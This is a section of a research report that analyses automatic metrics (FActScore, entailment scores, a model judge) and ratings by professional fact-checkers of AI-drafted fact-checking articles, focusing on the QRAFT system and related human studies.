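### Why the two comparisons disagree

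Here FActScore and the entailment score both compare a draft with the expert's article, and FActScore asks roughly the same question as S(R→D). Yet they put the two systems in opposite orders. (The first column of scores is for the single-prompt GPT-4o-mini drafts.)

| Measure | Comparison | One prompt | QRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment score | Expert's article, both directions | 0.34 | 0.30 |
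| FActScore | Expert articles, one direction | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Sources cited | Supplied evidence | about 30% | over 90% |

FActScore checks individual facts while SummaC checks whole sentences, which could account for this. A sentence with four facts, three of which appear in the expert's article, scores 0.75 under FActScore but may score almost nothing under SummaC, because no sentence of the reference entails all of it. QRAFT builds its drafts from many nuggets of evidence and may pack more of them into each sentence. A text written from one prompt may contain more general statements that almost any fact-check would entail, such as that experts disputed the claim.

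Alternatively, the one-prompt drafts may have covered more of what the expert wrote, which would raise S(D→R) without affecting FActScore. This seems less likely because those drafts used only about a third of the sources. Reporting the two directions separately and examining the sentences on which the two measures differ most would help to settle the question.

Neither explanation has much to do with how well the drafts justify their verdicts, so QRAFT's lower entailment score and higher FActScore are not evidence of how well it argues.

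### What FActScore misses in an argument

Min and colleagues built FActScore on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source contains no contradictions. They chose biographies partly because these fit the assumptions fairly well, but fact-checking articles fit all three badly.

Whether a statistic is misleading is often open to debate. Even with biographies, about 70 per cent of disagreements between two annotators about a fact came from real uncertainty over whether the source supported it. Fact-checking articles also quote the false claim along with the evidence against it, so a model that retrieves only the passage with the quotation could classify the claim as supported by the expert's article that refutes it.

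The most serious problem is that FActScore weights all facts equally. Suppose the draft about unemployment contains 60 atomic facts, and the verdict depends on one of them, that the governor's policies do not explain the rise. If the expert's article supports all 60, the draft scores 1, and it still scores 1 if the crucial fact is deleted. If the draft makes the point differently from the expert, the fact may count as unsupported, which lowers the score to 59/60, or 0.98. Deleting the fact then raises the score to 1. A developer who tuned a system on FActScore alone could end up with drafts that contain less argument.

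Min and colleagues acknowledged the general problem from the start. They say their metric does not apply to nuanced, open-ended or debatable facts, and they recommend reporting the average number of facts alongside it. They also give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Every statement in it is accurate, but it says she was excluded from the line of succession without explaining how she returned to it and became queen. A fact-check that lists its evidence and then announces a rating would lack an explanation in the same way.

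Other researchers have since shown that a misleading text can get a high score. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each atomic fact about one of the two men, so the paragraph scores 100 per cent even though the person it describes never existed. This is a problem for a metric used in fact-checking, because misleading claims often combine true statements in the same way.

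Padding can also produce a high score. *Core* (2024) showed that popular metrics of this type often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text, and proposed adding a step that selects informative facts before scoring. A system drafting a fact-checking article can easily pad it by restating the supplied claim and verdict several times, with almost no risk of error.

The score also depends on how the text is split into facts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) showed this by comparing several splitting methods. All of them missed some facts, and many produced statements that still contained more than one. *TriQua* (2026) presents a finer method that keeps the qualifications attached to each fact and checks every component, which makes errors easier to locate. According to the paper, the check can be too strict and reject acceptable statements. Few collections outside biographies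 have human judgements of individual facts, it adds, so researchers have little to test such methods on.

The automatic version of FActScore adds its own errors. With the best settings, Min and colleagues came within two percentage points of the human scores, but the best settings depended on which model wrote the biographies. When ChatGPT checked the facts with the help of retrieved passages, its estimates were off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points for the three systems tested. It still ranked the systems correctly, but their scores were at least 13 points apart. QRAFT and the baseline are only 9 points apart, which is close to the size of the larger errors. ChatGPT also erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts, so it would tend to score weak drafts too high.

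It is also unclear how well such scores reflect the *amount* of error in a long text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) says researchers had not systematically established this for routinely used metrics, and introduces a test with answers that get worse step by step.

### Successors that add recall

The closest thing to a reply from FActScore's own authors may be a later metric, VeriScore (2024), which Mohit Iyyer of the original team helped to write. It addresses two of the complaints. As *VeriFastScore* (2025) explains, it extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions and suggestions. It also combines precision with a form of recall. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the formulas, where s is the number of supported claims, a the number of all extracted claims, and K the number of correct claims one would expect in a good answer:

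P = s / a

R = min(s / K, 1)

The final score is the harmonic mean of P and R, like F1 in ROUGE. If K is 50, a draft with 20 claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.4, so it scores 0.57. A draft with 60 claims, 50 of them supported, has P = 0.83 and R = 1, so it scores 0.91. Under FActScore, the shorter draft would score 17 points higher.

This removes the advantage of writing very little, but any 50 supported claims are enough to reach K. A draft could get there with dates, job titles and place names and never mention the fact that decides the case. Two more recent proposals take importance into account. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a set of reference facts from retrieved documents and measures how well a text covers the relevant ones. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) presents VITAL, a set of metrics that are more sensitive to errors in key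 information.

Importance weights would suit fact-checking well. An editor could mark the three or four facts on which a verdict depends, and a draft that omitted one of them would lose a large part of its score. However, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects to all methods that represent a text as a flat list of yes-or-no checks, because such a list cannot express order or grouping. Weighting the items does not change this. In the unemployment example, an evaluator could use the list to check whether the draft mentions the rise in neighbouring states, but not whether it uses this rise to explain why the claim is only half true.

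### Citations that lead nowhere

Invented web addresses, which one of the interviewed experts had complained about, are easier to measure than the quality of an argument, because the system receives a fixed list of sources. A citation is hallucinated if it points to something that is not on the list, and the rate is:

H = (citations to sources outside the evidence set) / (all citations in the draft)

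If one of a draft's 20 citations leads to a page the system never received, H is 0.05. Computing H doesn't require a language model as a judge, so the result is easy to reproduce.

*New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles*, an account from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work, reports that QRAFT produced the fewest fabricated citations of the systems tested. QRAFT also cited more than 90 per cent of the available evidence, compared with about 30 per cent for the one-prompt baseline. For a claim with six sources, the median in Truong and Tian's sample, QRAFT would typically cite five or six and the baseline about two.

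These improvements help an editor, who would otherwise have to search for pages that do not exist. But a low rate shows only that the sources are real. A citation passes even if the page contradicts the sentence it is attached to, and a draft that cites a single real source has a perfect rate. Using more sources fixes the reliance on one source, but it does not ensure that the sources support the text, since the writer can mention all six in a row without drawing anything from them.

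Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, a search engine that writes answers with references, gave citations for 36.0 per cent of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6 per cent of those it did not support. Whether a sentence had a citation was therefore practically no help in judging whether it was right. QRAFT may well do better than this 2023 system, but the rate of hallucinated citations could not show whether it does.

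### Prometheus 2 as the judge

Sahnan and colleagues also had a model judge, Prometheus 2, grade the drafts. Kim, Suk and colleagues (*Prometheus 2*, 2024) trained it specifically to evaluate texts by other models. They wanted an alternative to proprietary judges such as GPT-4, which cost money to use and whose inner workings researchers cannot inspect.

For each text, the judge receives the original instruction, the response, a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5 and, usually, a reference answer that would deserve a 5. It writes a few sentences of feedback before giving a whole-number score, because earlier work had found that explaining first brings the scores closer to human ones.

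QRAFT beat the other systems on all four criteria that Sahnan and colleagues set. It also beat them on FActScore, but not on the entailment score. MBZUAI's summary that QRAFT did better than the other approaches on the automatic assessments is fair for most of the measures but leaves out the entailment score.

Unlike the other measures, a rubric lets an evaluator ask directly whether the article explains how the evidence leads to the verdict. But the published tests of Prometheus 2 give only modest grounds for confidence that the judge would apply the rubric as a fact-checker does.

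On FLASK, a collection of chatbot answers with human scores, the correlation with the human scores was 0.545 for the smaller version of Prometheus 2, 0.555 for the larger version and 0.679 for GPT-4. The smaller version's scores therefore account for about 30 per cent of the variation in the human ones. The answers came from four chatbots of very different ability, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-3.5, so the differences in quality were often plain. Two fact-checking drafts written by related models from the same evidence should be harder to tell apart.

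Removing the reference answer lowers the correlation from 0.545 to 0.425 for the smaller version and from 0.555 to 0.411 for the larger one. Kim and colleagues conclude that including a reference is crucial, and that training with one teaches the judge to base its decisions on it. For fact-checking articles, a judge without the expert's article agrees less with people, but a judge that has it may mark down a sound argument because it differs from the expert's. This is a subtler form of the weakness found in overlap metrics.

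The same judge can also give the same answer different scores on different runs. Kim and colleagues had each version score the same answers three times and measured the consistency with Krippendorff's alpha. On FLASK, alpha was 0.60 for the smaller version and 0.79 for the larger. Averaging over hundreds of articles hides most of this variation, but an editor who wanted a score for one draft would notice it.

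Kim and colleagues advise combining model judges with human evaluation. Sahnan and colleagues asked professional fact-checkers to rate the articles, and MBZUAI describes the outcome as "quite different".

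## The QRAFT experiment: ratings by professional fact-checkers

After the automatic tests, Sahnan and colleagues asked professional fact-checkers to rate a small set of articles without knowing who or what had written them. The fact-checkers rated the articles by professionals much higher than the rest. They saw almost no difference between QRAFT and the single-prompt baseline, although QRAFT had won on most of the automatic measures. They also commented that some drafts contained relevant facts but didn't explain what the facts meant for the claim, a fault that the automatic measures mostly miss.

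### Forty-eight articles on climate change

The trial used 12 claims about climate change, according to MBZUAI. Each claim had four articles, written by QRAFT, Storm, GPT-4o-mini with a single prompt, and a professional fact-checker. The reviewers rated the articles from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including evidence presentation, importance (how well the article explains why the claim was worth checking) and publishability. They also ranked the articles by how close they were to being publishable.

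Ranking reduces the effect of differences in how strictly fact-checkers rate. A strict fact-checker might give four articles 4, 2, 2 and 1 where a lenient colleague gives them 5, 3, 3 and 2. They disagree on every rating but put the articles in the same order. But the best of four poor articles still ranks first, so researchers also need the ratings to know whether any article was good enough to use.

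| Writer | Average publishability | Average × 12 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checker | 4.83 | 58 |
| QRAFT | 3.25 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 3.16 | 38 |
| Storm | 2.00 | 24 |

The products in the last column are whole numbers, apart from rounding errors, which suggests that each article received a single publishability rating. If so, at least ten of the 12 professional articles got a 5. QRAFT's lead over the baseline amounts to one point on one article. QRAFT used several agents and a larger model, yet the experts found its articles barely more usable than those a small model wrote in one go.

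On this scale, a 3 means a first draft that would save the fact-checker time. QRAFT and the baseline scored just above 3, and Storm scored a full point below 3. Storm is also an agent pipeline for long texts, but it did much worse than a single prompt. The experts complained that Storm and QRAFT sometimes included "extraneous details" with no bearing on whether the claim was true. Pipelines that gather a lot of material before writing may be especially prone to this.

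### Where the experts and the model judge differed

For evidence presentation, the experts' order was the reverse of the one that Prometheus 2, the model judge, had produced.

| Evidence presentation | Model judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| QRAFT | 4.56 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 4.11 | 3.62 |

The two columns of this table are hard to compare because they cover different claims. The judge graded drafts on the large collection used for the automatic tests, while the experts graded drafts on 12 climate claims. QRAFT could be better at presenting evidence in general but no better on climate change. The standard answers to common climate myths probably appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model might write a decent article on them from one prompt. QRAFT's fuller use of the sources would then matter less.

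The experts' preference for the baseline is also very slight. A gap of 0.17 is about two points in total over 12 articles, and it would disappear if one reviewer had scored two of the baseline's articles one point lower. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that the baseline presents evidence better, but the experts did not share the judge's clear preference for QRAFT. Running the judge on the same 48 articles would take little effort and would show how much of this disagreement comes from the claims and how much from the judge.

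Sahnan told MBZUAI that automatic evaluations only check whether the information in an article matches the reference, while human readers may be looking at other things. This describes the entailment score and FActScore well, since both compare a draft's statements with the expert's, but it is less true of the model judge, which graded the drafts against written criteria. Those criteria may have covered the right qualities without being enough for the judge to recognise them in a long text, but the trial was too small to establish that.

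### Emissions figures without an argument

The clearest case of a draft with facts but no argument is the generated article on the claim that the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide is natural. The article gave figures for emissions but never linked them to the claim.

A climate scientist supplies the link without noticing, but a reader who believes the claim can't. That reader might reasonably point out that plants, soils and oceans release far more carbon dioxide each year than people do, so a large figure for human emissions proves little. They could accept every number in the article and still think nature is responsible for the rise.

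What the article needed was a simple piece of accounting:

yearly rise = human emissions + natural release − natural uptake

People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but the amount in the atmosphere grows by only about 20 billion. Nature must therefore take up about 20 billion tonnes more than it releases, so it is slowing the rise, not causing it. Two more sentences explaining this would have turned the same emissions figures into a refutation.

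The omission would not affect FActScore, which does not count missing facts, and would hardly change the entailment score. If the expert's article has a hundred sentences and the draft lacks only the one that connects the figures to the claim, the draft's coverage of the expert's article falls by at most one percentage point. The entailment score averages this coverage with the comparison in the other direction, so it falls by only about half as much.

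Several of the same researchers later helped to organise the CheckThat! competition. In their plan for it, Struß and colleagues identify the inability to build coherent arguments from evidence as the main problem with machine-written articles. The published averages neither confirm nor contradict this, since QRAFT scored slightly higher on evidence presentation than on publishability. The conclusion is based mainly on what the experts wrote and said about particular drafts. These comments are better evidence of the problem than an average score, because a reviewer who gives a 3 may have disliked the argument or only the length.

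### What a justified verdict requires

The carbon dioxide draft had the correct verdict because the system had received it as input, but the draft did not justify that verdict. An article justifies its verdict when its premises, the statements it offers as reasons, meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How the carbon dioxide article could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The evidence backs the premise | It puts human emissions at 60 billion tonnes, and the source gives 40 |
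| Relevance | The premise bears on whether the claim is true | It rests the verdict on the number of countries that signed the Paris Agreement |
| Context | The article omits nothing that would change what the premise means for the claim | It reports how much carbon dioxide nature releases and leaves out how much nature takes up |
| Sufficiency | Taken together, the premises give a reader adequate reason for this verdict | It gives emissions figures and stops |

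An evaluator can check support, relevance and context one premise at a time, but sufficiency is a property of the whole set of premises. A score that averages over sentences or facts therefore cannot measure sufficiency, even if every individual check is right.

In 2017, Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues reviewed similar definitions from philosophy and computer science. They called an argument cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. "Acceptable" means worthy of belief, which is too loose for a fact-check because readers should be able to trace a premise to a source. Their definition does not list context separately, though it could count as part of sufficiency, since an omitted fact can defeat an argument that looked complete. It makes sense to check context separately in fact-checking articles because fact-checkers often see claims that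 are accurate but misleading, and their own articles can have the same fault.

Evidence can be sufficient for a verdict without proving it. Evidence about politics or health is rarely conclusive, and a fact-checker who waited for certainty would publish very little. Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on the rating scale. The carbon dioxide accounting is enough for "false", but if an organisation also uses "mostly false", the article should give readers a reason to choose one rating over the other.

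Relevance depends on what the claim means, which is often unclear. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, asked clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit. One user had written that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems. The experts could not tell whether this meant immediate relief or gradual improvement, and a study of one would provide little evidence about the other. Another believed that herbs help with "regulating" the menstrual cycle, which some experts took to mean easing symptoms and others skipping periods. An article about such a claim has to state the writer's interpretation before anyone can judge whether the premises are relevant.

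An article can meet all four conditions and still reach the wrong verdict, for example if a decisive document is missing from the evidence set. A stray detail, however, does not make a verdict unjustified. If an article properly refutes the carbon dioxide claim and also mentions the Paris Agreement, the argument still works. The experts were right to object to such details, but only as editing faults that waste the reader's time and can hide the two sentences that matter.

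The Polish fact-checker who compared an article's bullet points to a philosophical proof was describing sufficiency.

### Why a usable draft may not save time

QRAFT averaged 3.25, but MBZUAI reports that the experts told the researchers an article written entirely by AI would help less than it seems to. The fact-checker would have to compare every argument with the cited sources, which would take nearly as long as writing the article from scratch.

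A draft saves time only if checking and editing it take less time than writing an article from scratch. The experts could see from the text how much editing a draft needed, but they had to guess how long checking would take, because that requires opening the sources. Their ratings may therefore have reflected editing time more than the total time needed to use the draft. Researchers could find out whether drafts save time by timing fact-checkers as they produce finished articles with and without one.

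Checking remains necessary even when errors are rare, because long articles give them many chances to occur. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, tested four models from the first half of 2026 on questions about politics and current events. The most accurate was GPT-5.5, with 0.85 per cent of its claims marked false. In an article with 60 such claims, and if errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

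1 − (1 − 0.0085)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.40

The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers and the automated checker sometimes rejected claims that experts accepted. A model that works from supplied evidence may also make fewer mistakes than one that answers news questions. But if one draft in three or four contains a false statement, an editor still has to check every draft.

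Citing good sources did not guarantee accurate answers. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources of the four models, with an average quality score of 81.5 out of 100, but 41 per cent of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.5, whose sources scored 74.3.

The fact-checkers in the QRAFT trial found the drafts useful only for suggesting how an article might be organised. An outline has no facts to verify, so using a draft this way avoids most of the checking.

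### What twelve claims can establish

The trial is too small to reliably distinguish small differences between systems from chance. When two systems write about the same n claims, the standard error of their average difference in rating is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference across claims. If s is 1.2 points, a plausible value on a five-point scale, the standard error for 12 claims is 1.2 / √12 = 0.35, and the 95 per cent margin is about ±0.76 points.

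On publishability, the professionals lead QRAFT by 1.58, about twice that margin, and QRAFT leads Storm by 1.25, which also exceeds it. Both differences are probably real, at least for claims of this kind. QRAFT's lead of 0.09 over the baseline is far too small to show a real difference, as is the baseline's lead of 0.17 on evidence presentation. The researchers would need about 190 claims to shrink the margin to 0.17. At four articles per claim, that is 760 articles, and few fact-checking organisations could spare the staff to read them.

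The narrow choice of subject would remain a limitation even with more climate claims. Many climate myths are old, and scientists have published detailed replies that a model may have learned from. The science is often settled too, so a writer seldom has to weigh sources that disagree. This probably makes the task easier than usual for a machine. A claim about last week's budget speech has no published rebuttal to draw on, and a half-true claim needs an argument on each side. In the human trial, experts did not rate drafts on the difficult claims in AmbiguousSnopes, where the gap between professionals and machines could well be wider.

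Climate arguments can also require some science, and GPT-4o-mini might be worse at explaining the carbon balance than at writing an article that quotes a politician's voting record. The subject could therefore have made the task harder for the machines in some ways and easier in others, and a single-topic trial cannot separate the two effects.

### Whether the reviewers could tell

The reviewers did not know where the articles came from, but they may have guessed. Fact-checkers read each other's work, and the professional articles were already public, so a reviewer could have recognised one and known that an editor had approved it. This matters most for publishability, because the top score means "ready to publish" and a published article has in a sense already met that standard. The average of 4.83 is best read as a sign that the reviewers used the scale sensibly.

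In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people about news texts by humans and six language models. Participants could not reliably tell human-written texts from machine-written ones, but those who reported more expertise in the subject judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. Professional fact-checkers are highly expert readers of fact-checks, so they might notice a house style, or a quotation from an interview that no system could have conducted.

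Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row. Anyone who read all 48 articles in the QRAFT trial would have passed that point, and those articles were far longer than the texts in Loth and colleagues' study. Splitting the claims among several people reduces fatigue, but then different reviewers judge different claims, and a strict reviewer lowers the scores for the claims they receive. The comparison between systems is still valid as long as the same person rates all four articles on a claim.

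The professionals' articles averaged 3.25 on importance, while QRAFT's averaged 3.75. This suggests that reviewers who recognised their colleagues' work did not simply favour it on every criterion.

This result may simply reflect QRAFT's instructions, which included the interviewed experts' preferences. One of these was that an article should explain why the claim was worth checking. QRAFT could follow this instruction every time, whereas professional writers often leave the explanation out, since only some organisations require it and regular readers may not need it. The same articles scored 3.25 on importance and 4.83 on publishability, so the reviewers evidently did not regard the explanation as essential. Averaging the criteria into a single score would therefore give QRAFT credit for something editors do not need.

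### How much experts disagree

Fact-checking organisations usually reach the same verdict when they check the same claim. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) cites earlier research that found very high agreement. But they may still disagree about an article, because they differ over format and sources. A reviewer from an organisation that writes its verdicts as full sentences might send back a draft that ends with the single word "false". An article based on public documents could be exemplary in a newsroom that accepts nothing else, but under-researched in one that relies on telephone interviews.

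Several studies have found low agreement among experts even on questions narrower than the quality of an article. Wilde and colleagues had subject specialists with fact-checking experience decide whether individual claims were true, using guidelines the group had developed together. On the final test, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39. The experts mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, and seldom about the facts themselves. For instance, they disagreed about whether the evidence justified the word "most" in a claim that most states openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure.

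Differences in strictness are the least harmful kind of disagreement between reviewers in a trial like QRAFT's, because they shift all of a reviewer's ratings in the same direction and don't change the ranking. Better guidelines can also partly correct them. When the NewsBench team refined its guidelines for classifying sources, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82. But written guidance may help less with deciding whether an argument is sufficient, which is much harder than deciding whether a source is scholarly or journalistic.

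Joseph and colleagues found a more fundamental disagreement. They gave five clinical experts the same claims and the same ten summaries of clinical trials for each claim. The experts discussed the guidelines over three rounds and then judged how far the evidence supported the claims. In the last round, kappa was 0.124 for the overall judgement. This figure overstates the disagreement. All five experts agreed on three of the five claims, but 20 of the 25 judgements carried the same label, "no relevant abstracts", so chance alone would produce at least 64 per cent agreement (0.8 × 0.8), and kappa counts only agreement beyond chance.

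Another of their results matters more for the definition of a justified verdict, because it suggests that careful readers cannot always settle whether evidence is relevant by checking it. The experts often disagreed about whether a trial was relevant to the claim, with a kappa of only 0.155. They agreed well on whether it tested the right treatment (0.714) but poorly on whether it measured the right outcome (0.200). The study covered only five claims, so the exact values are uncertain, and the researchers warn against generalising from them.

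Even on a question with a fairly clear answer, one expert is an imperfect substitute for a panel. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), physicians checked whether machine-written clinical summaries contained particular facts. Agreement between a single physician and the majority of seven, measured by kappa, was 0.67 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83). Judging whether an article is publishable involves many such decisions and a good deal of taste. If each article in the QRAFT trial received one rating, another fact-checker could easily have scored it a point higher or lower. Such differences tend to cancel out in the average of 12, but they rule out conclusions about any single draft.

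Random disagreement among reviewers is unlikely to explain the large gap between professional and generated articles, because nearly every reviewer would have had to err in the same direction on nearly every claim. A shared bias, perhaps from recognising colleagues' work, is a more plausible threat to the result, and adding more reviewers from the same profession would not remove it.

### Evidence from newer models

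As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. The CheckThat! competition in September was an opportunity to do so, because teams submitted complete articles, but the organisers scored them automatically, as Truong and Tian describe. The only expert ratings of full machine-written fact-checks therefore concern models from 2024.

Results on related tasks suggest that those ratings are out of date. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested notes that language models wrote for Community Notes, the system on X in which users add corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's contributions. The models' notes competed with notes by people in the same rating system, and the models were able to meet the platform's standard at scale. Unlike the QRAFT trial, this test took place under real conditions. But a note is only a few sentences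 long, and its raters are users with no professional duty to check the sources.

Peer review of scientific papers requires a skill closer to the one QRAFT lacked, since a reviewer has to explain why evidence does or does not support a conclusion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and machine reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, matched or surpassed the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of the papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4 per cent. Two other models matched or surpassed the best-rated reviewer on about 30 per cent. For comparison, QRAFT's average publishability rating was more than 1.5 points below the professionals'.

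The scientists also found that the AI reviewers raised more significant points than the humans but were less often correct. If fact-checking articles by newer models followed this pattern, the carbon dioxide draft would now include the missing argument about natural uptake, and the editor would mainly worry about whether the figures in it were right.

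## Two other human evaluations: journalists and short verdicts

Two studies presented in 2025 also had people compare machine-written explanations with professional ones, and in both, raters more often preferred the machine-written ones. These results seem to conflict with the QRAFT trial, where blinded fact-checkers rated the professionals' articles far higher, but the raters in these two studies read short texts instead of full articles and were not asked whether a text was ready to publish.

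### What 103 journalists rated

*Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto) describes a system that starts with only the claim, whereas QRAFT is given the evidence and the verdict. A language model first turns the claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five written assuming it is true and five assuming it is false. If the claim is that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying federal Covid unemployment benefits, one question is whether any records show another state starting later. The system searches the web for each question, summarises what it finds and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A small classifier predicts the verdict from how many times each answer occurs. GPT-4o-mini then writes an article, and a final step condenses it into a summary.

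The best version of the classifier rated political claims on a six-step scale and was correct or one step off 80 per cent of the time. Some of the articles therefore support a wrong verdict.

Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Of these, 93 per cent had dedicated fact-checking experience, and 77 per cent had more than two years of it. The journalists first read a description of the process, with a diagram and a worked example, and rated how explainable, transparent and trustworthy the process was. Then, for each of five claims, they rated the questions, a sample of the answers, and the summary with its verdict. They also compared the summary with one by a human fact-checker, but did not rate the full articles.

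| What the journalists rated | Average, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The process | 3.48 |
| The ten questions | 3.86 |
| The answers to the questions | 3.65 |
| How fully the summary covers the claim | 3.60 |
| How well the summary supports the verdict | 3.57 |
| Factual agreement with the human summary | 3.39 |
| Credibility and rigour compared with the human summary | 3.69 |

The item on support for the verdict comes closest to measuring whether the verdict is justified. The paper reports that 85.7 per cent of these ratings were positive, but this includes the 31.1 per cent that were only "adequate". About 55 per cent were higher than "adequate", and one in seven was lower.

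These ratings measure how well the summary *appears* to support the verdict. The material for the five claims did not include the source pages, so a summary with an invented statistic could have scored 5. The researchers also meant the study to catch invented facts, which is difficult without the sources. The human summary would help raters only if it covered the same fact.

The journalists found the generated summary more credible and rigorous than the human-written one in 60 per cent of the comparisons, and found the two equal in another 21 per cent. The paper does not mention hiding from them which summary was generated. They had also just studied how the system works but had no similar account of the human fact-checker's work, and a conclusion may look more rigorous to readers who have followed the steps behind it.

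The journalists judged the two summaries factually aligned in only 67 per cent of cases. If both percentages cover the same comparisons, then in at least 14 per cent of them a journalist saw a factual mismatch but still found the generated summary at least as credible as the other. The generated summary may have made a different but sound argument, or the journalist may have trusted a fluent text that was wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores.

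Another weakness is that the study used only five claims. The 95 per cent confidence interval for support runs from 3.48 to 3.65, a width consistent with 515 independent ratings (103 journalists times five claims). That many ratings give a precise average for these five summaries, but they are much weaker evidence of how the system would do on other claims.

Altoe and colleagues conclude that such systems should augment journalists rather than replace them. They base this on written comments in which participants asked for clear criteria for selecting sources and assessing bias. The advice is sensible, but the study did not test it, since no journalist used the system to produce an article. Taken alone, the comparison with human summaries would support replacing journalists.

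### Short texts judged in pairs

In *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024) tested systems that retrieve documents and then write a few sentences about a claim. They call these texts verdicts, but the texts are justifications in the sense used so far in this report.

The claims came from Full Fact in three styles: the original neutral wording, a social media version and an emotional version. For example, "Face masks can cause low oxygen levels in the body" became a post by somebody "really scared" of wearing a mask. The researchers compared four kinds of retrieval and five language models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models wrote with no example (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot) or, for one Llama 2 model, after further training on such texts (fine-tuned).

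They also varied what the system could search. The best retriever ranked the right article first for 96 per cent of neutral claims when it searched Full Fact's finished articles. It found a relevant passage among its top ten results for 68 per cent when it could search only the sources those articles link to. A fact-checker with a new claim would get results closer to the second figure, but the human raters saw only texts based on finished articles.

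Three of the four automatic metrics, ROUGE, SummaC and BARTScore, compared the generated text with the retrieved material. BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds one text given the other. The fourth, GoldSim, used BARTScore to compare the generated text with the reference. BARTScore and GoldSim values are negative, and values closer to zero are better. These are the scores for the larger Llama 2 model, which wrote the texts for the human evaluation, when it received whole articles:

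| Setup | ROUGE | BARTScore | SummaC | GoldSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.17 | −1.89 | 0.34 | −2.73 |
| One-shot | 0.16 | −2.31 | 0.32 | −2.90 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.10 | −2.08 | 0.39 | −2.59 |

The three raters were volunteers, one a senior researcher and the other two master's graduates. All were experts in language technology who knew how misinformation spreads on social media, but the paper does not describe them as fact-checkers. They compared two texts about the same claim at a time and chose which had more supporting information, which responded better to the claim's emotion, and which was the better reply overall. Each of the 72 claims had four texts, one from each of the three setups plus the reference, which makes six pairs per claim and 432 in total.

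The raters largely preferred the zero-shot and one-shot texts to both the fine-tuned model's texts and the references for information, and also preferred them overall. Yet one-shot had the worst score on three of the four metrics, and the fine-tuned model came closest to the references.

Metrics and raters agreed about emotion, where the references and the fine-tuned texts did best. But the references for the social media and emotional claims were ChatGPT rewrites that people had edited. They included phrases such as "I understand your frustration", and the fine-tuned model learned to produce similar phrases. Only the neutral references were in Full Fact's own words, and the raters' overall preference for zero-shot and one-shot texts was strongest for neutral claims.

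Russo and colleagues suggest that Full Fact's texts lost because the organisation writes them to accompany an article that gives the full context. In one of their examples, which makes this plausible, the claim is that, according to research, nearly half of people who catch Covid develop depression afterwards. Full Fact replies in two sentences that the study measured depression among survivors but not whether it began after the infection, which is enough to reject the claim.

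The zero-shot text is much longer. It gives the study's figure of 48 per cent and usefully adds that the researchers did not compare these people with anyone who had not had Covid. It ends by saying the study suggests that people with depression may be more likely to have long-term symptoms after Covid, but none of the ten passages the system retrieved supports this. A rater who had to pick the text with more supporting information would probably choose the zero-shot text, and could not tell from the claim and the two replies alone that this finding is unsupported.

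The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.7 overall and 0.8 on information. This is far higher than the agreement among the clinical experts in the study by Joseph and colleagues, but the question was also much easier, because two people can agree on which text contains more information without knowing whether any of it is true or sufficient.

The study also showed why relying on a single reference can be a problem. Some texts scored well on SummaC but poorly on GoldSim, often because the full article contained several arguments and the system had picked different ones from those in the reference.

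### Rating a text alone or beside an expert's

Most items in the journalists' questionnaire concerned one text at a time, while Russo and colleagues always showed two. Work on machine-written stories suggests that this difference matters most for inexperienced raters. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, 2021) reports that crowdworkers, unlike English teachers, could not tell generated stories from human-written ones. The crowdworkers' judgements improved when they saw the two side by side, which helped them calibrate their ratings.

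Teachers seem to judge stories by a standard they already have, since they preferred human stories even when they rated human and machine stories separately. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three other teachers rated 200 human stories and 200 by GPT-2, an early and weak model, in random order. They also preferred the human stories, though the difference in grammar was unclear. Professional fact-checkers probably have a similar standard for articles, but seeing a polished professional article beside the drafts may still have led them to rate the drafts lower in the QRAFT trial.

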